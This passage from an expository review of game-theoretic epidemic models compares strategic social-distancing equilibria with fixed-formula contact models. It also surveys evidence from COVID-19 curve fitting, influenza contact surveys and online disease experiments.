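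Mutation can also allow coexistence. In the two-strain game of Maitra and colleagues, strain H has both a higher reproduction number and a higher transmission rate than strain L, and an infection with one strain can turn into the other. The two cannot coexist when mutation runs only from L to H, because L then loses cases to a strain that already outcompetes it. When mutation runs only from H to L, H keeps producing new L cases, and both strains persist if the mutation rate is below β_Hγ_L/β_L − γ_H. Above that threshold, H loses cases faster than it can replace them, and only L remains. The threshold follows from the steady-state equations and does not depend on the amount of distancing, because distancing reduces the transmission of both strains by the same proportion.

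It is harder to prove that an epidemic settles down when there are two viruses. If people don't change their behaviour in response to the epidemic, the two-virus model is monotone, a property that ensures convergence to an equilibrium from almost every starting point. The 2026 paper proves that distancing destroys this property. In the basic version, however, the model reduces to the single-virus game once the weaker virus has gone, and the swings in that game die away. The paper found apparently permanent cycles only after adding a preference for doing what others do, and even then some starting points led to a steady state.

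### When some people never adjust

People may also differ in whether they respond to risk. Some go out from habit however common the infection is, and others always keep their distance.

In the single-virus example with a distancing cost of 1 and γ = 0.1, prevalence is 16.7 per cent when everyone responds to risk. If part of the population never distances, the rest distance more. Solving the equations for the two groups shows that this keeps prevalence at 16.7 per cent as long as no more than 62.5 per cent of the population never distances. If 80 per cent never distance, everyone else distances all the time and prevalence rises to 25 per cent.

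Likewise, up to 37.5 per cent of people can distance permanently without lowering prevalence, because those who respond to risk will go out more. Average infection levels would therefore be poor evidence of how many people behave as the theory assumes. Data on individuals would be more informative, since at this prevalence people who never distance are infected 20 per cent of the time and people who always distance only 11 per cent.

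Mixing imitators with people who respond directly to risk does not change the steady state either, since imitators also stop switching when both actions have the same payoff. It may change the path to that state, though. If a few people go out as soon as prevalence falls below the threshold, imitators will have someone to copy, which should make the overshoot smaller.

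## What strategic models predict that simple epidemic models do not

A strategic model requires estimates of what people lose by distancing and how bad they think infection would be. Ordinary epidemic models need neither, so these estimates are worth collecting only if they change the predictions, which they do mainly when circumstances change. If a disease becomes more contagious, or people recover from it faster, a strategic model can predict the opposite change in prevalence from simpler models.

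### Three ways to model contact

The ordinary SIS model keeps the contact rate fixed. A common alternative multiplies the transmission rate by a factor f(I), which is 1 when nobody is infected and falls as prevalence rises:

dI/dt = f(I)βI(1 − I) − γI

The modeller chooses f, usually because it looks plausible or fits past data. Capasso and Serio's *A generalization of the Kermack–McKendrick deterministic epidemic model* (1978) is an early example for an SIR epidemic.

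Wang, Gracy and colleagues (2021), in *Suppressing the endemic equilibrium in SIS epidemics*, use f(I) = 1 − 2I for a set of linked subpopulations. They present it as a rule that local policymakers follow, but the equation would be the same if people cut their contacts by this amount of their own accord. Contacts stop completely when half of a subpopulation is infected, so prevalence stays below one half if it starts there. Setting dI/dt to zero gives (1 − 2I)(1 − I) = 1/R0, and therefore

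I = [3 − √(1 + 8/R0)]/4

At R0 = 2, this is 19 per cent, compared with 50 per cent at a fixed contact rate.

In a game, f comes from people's choices, so it can change with how much they lose by distancing, how much they lose by becoming infected, and what they expect to happen.

### What stays the same

All three kinds of model have the same invasion threshold when people are rational. At zero prevalence there is no infection to avoid, so nobody distances and f(0) = 1. The first few cases then multiply at the rate β − γ, which is positive exactly when R0 is above 1. Self-interested distancing can limit an epidemic but cannot prevent one. (Distancing under the logit rule sometimes can.)

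Because the models share a threshold, the earliest case counts are also little help in determining which model is right, but the predicted paths separate later. An example is the benchmark game with β = 0.81, γ = 0.3 and c = 0.5, with the numbers treated as continuous rates, very patient people and 1 per cent of the population infected at the start. With a fixed contact rate, prevalence passes 37 per cent after about nine periods and continues rising to 63 per cent. In the game, it follows the same curve up to 37 per cent and then stops rising. Under the formula of Wang and colleagues, growth slows from the beginning. Prevalence takes 9.6 periods to reach 20 per cent instead of 6.6, and levels off gradually at 25 per cent.

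The game's path has a sharp corner because everyone has the same costs and only two actions. If costs differed, some people would start distancing earlier than others, which would round the corner and make the path look much more like one from a formula.

### Changes with opposite effects

The table gives long-run prevalence in the benchmark example, again for very patient people.

| | Fixed contact rate | Formula f(I) = 1 − 2I | Equilibrium choice |
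|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 63% | 25% | 37% |
| Transmission rate one fifth lower (β = 0.648) | 54% | 21% | 46% |
| Faster recovery (γ = 0.4) | 51% | 19% | 49% |
| Still faster recovery (γ = 0.5) | 38% | 14% | 38% |
| Cost of distancing halved (c = 0.25) | 63% | 25% | 12% |

No formula based on prevalence alone can reproduce the last column. In a steady state with infection, f(I)(1 − I) = γ/β. The left-hand side falls as prevalence rises for any decreasing f, so prevalence must rise with β and fall with γ.

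In a mixed equilibrium, by contrast, prevalence stays at the indifference level, c/(βL). For patient people, the loss from infection, L = (1 − c)/γ, does not depend on β, so prevalence halves if β doubles. People accept the same daily risk of infection as before, and a more contagious disease reaches that risk with fewer people infected.

This reversal occurs only when β is high enough for people to distance. Below β = γ/(1 − c), nobody distances, and long-run prevalence rises with β as in the ordinary model. Prevalence peaks at c when β = γ/(1 − c), where distancing begins, and falls as β increases further. In the benchmark, the peak is at β = 0.6, with half of the population infected.

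Faster recovery makes L smaller, so people distance less and prevalence rises in proportion to γ until distancing stops at γ = β(1 − c), which is 0.405 in the benchmark. Above that value, faster recovery lowers prevalence, as in simple epidemic models. This is why prevalence in the table rises from 37 to 49 per cent and then falls to 38 per cent. If L is fixed, the rise disappears, as in the myopic game.

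The number of new infections rises even more than prevalence. When γ goes from 0.3 to 0.4, new infections per period rise from 11 to 20 for every hundred people. Patient people are no better or worse off in the long run, because their average loss is still c. A treatment that shortened the illness by a quarter would lead to many more illnesses, and people would take all of its benefit as extra freedom to go out.

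Neither of the simpler models includes the cost of distancing. A modeller who wanted to predict the effect of a subsidy could make f steeper by hand, but would need to know by how much, which the game is meant to determine.

Writing the formula in terms of risk, f(βI), instead of prevalence recovers some of this. A higher β then lowers prevalence if a 1 per cent rise in risk makes people cut contacts by more than 1 per cent. However, faster recovery still lowers prevalence under any such formula. To reverse that effect, f must also depend on how long the illness lasts.

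### When a formula can replace the game

In the two-action SIS game with no final date, people's choices depend only on whether prevalence is above or below the indifference level. A formula with a jump at that level therefore predicts their behavior correctly as long as payoffs, the disease and people's expectations about policy stay the same.

A smoother formula is possible when people can choose how much to distance. Schnyder, Molina and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nash epidemics*, solved an SIR game of this kind exactly, where earlier work had relied on numerical solutions. Time is measured in units of the length of an infection, and k is the number of people an infected person would infect per unit of time if everyone were susceptible. Normally k equals R0. Reducing it costs each person (R0 − k)² per unit of time. If L is the cost of an infection and s_f is the share of people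 who are never infected, equilibrium behaviour is

k = R0 − (L·s_f/2)·I

Distancing is therefore proportional to prevalence throughout the epidemic.

The proof depends on s, the share of people still susceptible, cancelling out. People in the model do not know whether they have already been infected, so they multiply the benefit of distancing by s, their chance of still being susceptible. A susceptible person who avoids infection today has probability s_f/s of never being infected, so avoiding it is worth L·s_f/s. Multiplying this by s gives L·s_f, which does not depend on s. If people knew their own state and only susceptible people distanced, s would not cancel. Schnyder and colleagues report that numerical solutions for that case look broadly similar, except that distancing is strongest slightly after the peak of infection rather than exactly at it.

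Olson and Reluga cite this uniqueness result for SIR games without a final date. *Self-organized social distancing during epidemics* (Schnyder, Molina and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper, extends the proportional rule to epidemics in which transmission depends on the behaviour of both infectious and susceptible people.

The result gives modellers a reason to use formulas that they had previously just assumed. But the slope, L·s_f/2, varies with s_f, the share of people who escape infection. With R0 = 4, this share is about 2 per cent if nobody distances and approaches 25 per cent as the cost of infection becomes very high, so the response to each unit of perceived cost is about twelve times stronger for a very severe disease than for a mild one. Estimating the slope from a mild epidemic and scaling it up in proportion to severity would greatly underestimate distancing in a severe one.

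Schnyder and colleagues also calculate that, at R0 = 4, distancing begins to lower the peak noticeably when L is about 59 and to reduce the total number of infections when L is about 139. Complete isolation costs 16 per unit of time in this model, so these values equal the cost of isolating completely for roughly four and nine times the length of an illness. Below the first value, a model with fixed contact rates would predict the epidemic almost as well.

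The exact solution assumes no government intervention, hospitals that never get full enough to make infection more dangerous, and no vaccine arriving soon. Schnyder and colleagues' rough criterion is that an approaching vaccine affects behaviour if it arrives within L/R0² illness-lengths. For L = 400 and R0 = 4, that is 25 illness-lengths, or about eight months for a ten-day illness.

An SIS epidemic has no final share of people who escape, so the proof does not carry over. A similar rule does hold in a steady state. Suppose that a susceptible person can give up any fraction u of their contacts at a cost of Ku² per period. The best choice is

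u = βLI/(2K)

as long as this is below 1. The formula of Wang and colleagues is then correct when βL happens to equal 4K. If the disease becomes more contagious, or the loss from infection changes, the 2 in their formula has to change too. The reversed effect of β also survives in this version. With L fixed, a more contagious disease has lower prevalence whenever people are already giving up more than half of their contacts.

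Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in the 1970s that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another because people adapt to the new policy. The thesis *Essays on Behavioral Epidemic Modeling* provides some evidence of this in epidemics. It finds that people's sensitivity to epidemic indicators during COVID-19 varied with cumulative deaths, vaccination coverage and signs of fatigue, so a formula with a constant slope would stop matching actual behaviour over time.

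### What would count as evidence of choice

A model that sets distancing by a fixed formula and a model in which people choose strategically can both predict more distancing when prevalence is higher. Evidence that people are choosing has to come from cases where something else changes while prevalence stays the same. People who weigh the burden of protection against the harm of infection should protect themselves more when protection is less burdensome or infection is worse. If they know the rules of the game and the current risk, their own past infections should not affect how much they distance.

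Even these findings would show only that individuals respond to incentives. Behaviour is strategic only if people also consider what others will do, for example by relaxing when they expect others to be careful, and few studies measure this.

### Evidence from epidemic curves

Epidemic models usually fit data better when behaviour responds to the epidemic. *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* (Pant, Lalovic and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed transmission rate with three formulas under which transmission falls as deaths rise, fitting each to COVID-19 deaths in 19 US states and the District of Columbia from March to July 2020. Each formula fitted better than the fixed rate in at least 18 of the 20 places.

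The fixed-rate model also underestimated R0 yet overestimated total infections. In this model, an epidemic can peak only because it runs out of susceptible people. When caution has slowed the spread, fitting the model therefore gives a low R0, and the predicted epidemic continues until enough people are immune. Pant and colleagues found the same errors in artificial data for which they knew the correct answers.

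An SIS epidemic would lead to a similar error. Someone who observed the benchmark equilibrium prevalence of 37 per cent and applied the ordinary formula, prevalence = 1 − 1/R0, would conclude that R0 was 1.6, when it is actually 2.7.

All twenty places had a clear rise, peak and fall in deaths because Pant and colleagues excluded places that did not. Stay-at-home orders were in force during this period. The better fit therefore shows that transmission responded to the epidemic, but not whether people chose to distance or governments made them.

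*Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) compared three behavioural models on the first wave in nine regions. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Epidemic modelling and the challenge of accounting for human behaviour*, the models that used a formula often matched or outperformed those driven by data on behaviour, at both fitting and forecasting the wave. Forecasters can therefore manage without a full theory of choice when conditions are stable.

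Hong, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, came closer to testing a game-theoretic model. In their model, people imitate whichever behaviour has the higher payoff, and the advantage of complying with distancing guidelines depends on both prevalence and how many others comply. They inferred the payoffs from COVID-19 hospitalisations in four US states, then forecast the next 60 and 90 days. Fitted to 120 days of data, their model had a typical forecast error 31 to 56 per cent lower in Texas, Arizona and California than a standard model with only seasonal changes in transmission. It was not clearly more accurate in Colorado, probably because seasonal changes alone produced a winter wave.

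The inferred payoffs are harder to trust than the forecasts. California's first 90 days of data implied that people would not keep complying even when infection was common, while 120 days of data implied that complying was the better choice at such times, whatever others did. Preferences probably did not change that much in a month. A change in government policy could have shifted the estimates in the same way, since the model does not represent mandates separately.

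In two of the six scenarios that Hong and colleagues tested with artificial data, both with a single large wave, the model fitted the data about as closely as in the others, but the typical errors in the payoffs were almost as large as the payoffs themselves. The same epidemic curve can therefore be consistent with very different motives. The comparison in the four states was with a model that had no behavioural response, so it does not show that a model with imitation or payoffs forecasts better than a simple formula would.

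Forecast tests are still uncommon. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 review of COVID-19 models in which behaviour responds to the epidemic. The review found that 68 per cent of the studies had fitted their models to data, but only 25 per cent had compared forecasts with what happened.

### Evidence from people's contacts

With records of contacts, researchers do not have to infer behaviour from infections. *Endogenous social distancing and its underappreciated impact on the epidemic curve* (Gosak, Kraemer and colleagues, 2021) uses data from the UK's Flusurvey, in which volunteers report their symptoms and contacts online. During the influenza seasons of 2012 and 2013, when there were no notable government restrictions on contact, healthy people reduced their contacts by about 30 to 35 per cent and sick people by about 50 to 55 per cent.

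Their game includes concern for others, so sick people also have a reason to stay at home. It predicts that when sick people stay at home, healthy people will go out more because it is safer, and vice versa. This is a strategic prediction, but the data contradicted it, since sick people had fewer contacts in the same weeks that healthy people did. Gosak and colleagues suggest that social norms or imitation may be responsible.

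However, the test is weaker than it looks. Influenza was more common in some weeks than in others, and both groups may have responded to that. Their contacts would then move together even if each group relaxed somewhat when the other was careful. Gosak and colleagues acknowledge that cold weather and school holidays could have had the same effect. A better test would compare weeks with equal amounts of influenza.

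The large reduction among sick people is more informative. Some were no doubt too ill to go out, but the reduction suggests that models in which infected people behave normally, such as Guo and Laurière's version of the SIS game, leave out an important part of voluntary distancing.

Gosak and colleagues simulated an epidemic in which people respond as they did in the survey. The peak and the total number of cases were similar to those from immobilising 40 to 50 per cent of the population. They had to extrapolate, because the survey covered weeks in which 3 to 8 per cent of people were ill and the simulated epidemic went much higher.

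People also distanced voluntarily during COVID-19. In Sweden, which did not impose the kind of lockdown used elsewhere in Europe, Gosak and colleagues report that mobility fell by 31 per cent on public transport and 11 per cent at workplaces between the start and the peak of the first wave. By comparison, they cite an estimate that the UK's lockdown reduced contacts by 75 per cent. Government recommendations and news from abroad changed at the same time as prevalence, so the Swedish figures do not isolate the response to prevalence.

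Sexually transmitted infections should be the best place to look for SIS behaviour, because people who recover from gonorrhoea or chlamydia can be infected again. But most of the evidence concerns HIV, from which people do not recover. Condom use spread widely during the HIV epidemic, and Pant and colleagues cite an estimate that it averted about 100 million infections between 1990 and 2019. Public campaigns and cheaper condoms contributed to this spread, so the estimate indicates how much protection people adopted but not why.

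Beliefs about treatment provide a more specific test, since effective treatment lowers the loss from infection without directly changing prevalence. A 2004 meta-analysis by Crepaz, Hart and Marks found that people were more likely to have unprotected sex if antiretroviral treatment had made them less concerned about it, or if they believed that treatment prevented transmission. A model of choice predicts this, but a formula based on prevalence does not. The direction of cause is uncertain, though, because people who already prefer unprotected sex may be quicker to believe that it is safe.

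### Experiments with virtual diseases

Surveys depend on people's memory and their willingness to admit risky behaviour. *Modelling pandemic behaviour using an economic multiplayer game* points out that they also make it hard to separate causes from correlations. In an experiment, researchers can set the costs and the disease themselves.

Chen, Griffith and colleagues (2013), in *Behavioral Responses to Epidemics in an Online Experiment*, had people play an SIS game very close to the two-action model. Each of two groups began with 53 players and played for 45 rounds. In every round, healthy players saw the previous round's prevalence and chose whether to buy perfect protection for the next round. Without it, they became infected with probability 0.8 times prevalence, and infection lasted four rounds. Players earned 0.6 points for each healthy round and 0.1 for each sick one. Protection cost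 0.35 points per round in one group and 0.45 in the other. Players received a gift card worth their total score.

The main findings were:

- At the same prevalence, players in the low-cost group were about 20 percentage points more likely to protect themselves. In one of the four statistical models, the difference was only 10 points and not significant.
- A rise of 10 points in prevalence increased protection by 4 to 5 points in round 10, and by 22 to 23 points at the end of the game.
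- Players whose risky choices had led to infection half of the time were about 12.5 points more likely to protect themselves than those infected a quarter of the time.
- When prevalence stayed at 20 per cent, protection declined by 6 to 10 points every ten rounds.

The effect of cost is the clearest evidence that players were making choices, since a formula based only on prevalence would predict no difference between the groups. But each cost was tried in only one group, and everybody in a group shared the same epidemic, so anything else that made one group more careful could look like an effect of cost. Repeating the game with many small groups would solve this.

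The effect of past infections suggests that players were learning the risk from experience. It does not fit a formula or a fully rational player, who would know that past bad luck does not change the odds. Most players also did not follow a threshold rule, although the two-action model predicts one for both myopic and far-sighted players.

The most surprising result is how much protection players bought. Many bought it even after the disease had become endemic, and prevalence stayed well below the 69 per cent at which it would settle without protection, given an R0 of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. Players lost 0.5 points for each round they were sick, so in the units of the two-action model c was 0.7 in the group with cheaper protection and 0.9 in the other. Far-sighted players who cared only about their average score would protect themselves only above a prevalence of 73 per cent in the first group, and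 at no prevalence in the second. Prevalence would settle below 73 per cent even without protection, so by this calculation nobody should have bought protection once the disease had become endemic.

One possible reason is that players disliked risk. Those who chose protection at their first opportunity, before they had experienced the disease, also chose it more often later. Another possible reason is that they counted the full cost of an illness without considering what they would have to spend to stay healthy. Players who reasoned this way would buy protection when prevalence exceeded 22 per cent in the group with cheaper protection and 28 per cent in the other. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but either would keep prevalence below the far-sighted equilibrium.

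Players could have eradicated the disease by all protecting themselves for four rounds in a row. They never did, which agrees with the prediction that self-interested people do not eliminate an endemic infection.

*Spontaneous social distancing in response to a simulated epidemic* (Kleczkowski, Maharaj and colleagues, 2015) tested how people react to prevalence when there are no other human players. Each of 230 unpaid participants controlled one person in a simulated SIR epidemic of 2,500 people, and chose how many of up to 48 neighbours to meet each day. The computer gave the other 2,499 people the same attitude to risk as the participant, so participants could not benefit from the caution of people who behaved differently.

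Kleczkowski and colleagues modelled the responses by assuming that people give up a fraction I^a of their contacts, where I is the infected share of their neighbours. Setting a = 1 gives Schnyder and colleagues' proportional rule. The typical estimate was about 0.14, so participants cut their contacts by more than half when a single neighbour was infected, but only by about 80 per cent when a fifth of their neighbours were. The estimates exclude days on which participants did not cut contacts, so the average response over all days was weaker. People may react more to the presence of a disease than to its exact prevalence, at least in a game that gives them no reason to calculate.

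In simulations based on these responses, 82 per cent of the population eventually caught the disease, whereas everyone caught it when nobody responded. The peak fell much more, from 67 to 23 per cent, and the epidemic lasted about 50 per cent longer.

The best sign that people think beyond the current number of cases comes from *Disease avoidance threatens social cohesion in a large-scale social networking experiment*, which paid 2,879 participants to maintain social ties and penalised them for infections. Participants avoided both infected people and healthy people with infected neighbours. They were anticipating who would be infectious next, which neither a formula nor a myopic rule based on current infections would predict. They were less far-sighted about their social ties, and let their networks deteriorate even though the penalties for infection were fairly low.

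Experiments in which players can exploit one another's caution are closer still to the theory. In *Social distancing in networks* (2020), five people at different positions in a network decide at the same time whether to distance at a known cost, and the theory predicts that in some networks too few of them will distance. The infection lasts only one round, so the game has no endemic level to compare with an SIS equilibrium. Real-world tests of the feedback between risk, norms and epidemics are still limited, according to *Effect of local versus global risk and normative information*, a protocol for a trial that uses epidemic games on mobile phones.

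Of these studies, only Chen and colleagues' experiment has people make repeated choices in an SIS epidemic that their own behaviour drives. It varied the cost of protection but not the disease, so the reversed effects of transmission and recovery remain untested. Small changes to the same game would test them directly. If protection cost 0.15 points and everything else stayed the same, far-sighted players should hold prevalence at about 13 per cent. Shortening the illness from four rounds to two should then raise prevalence to 27 per cent, whereas if nobody used protection, it would fall from 69 to 38 per cent.
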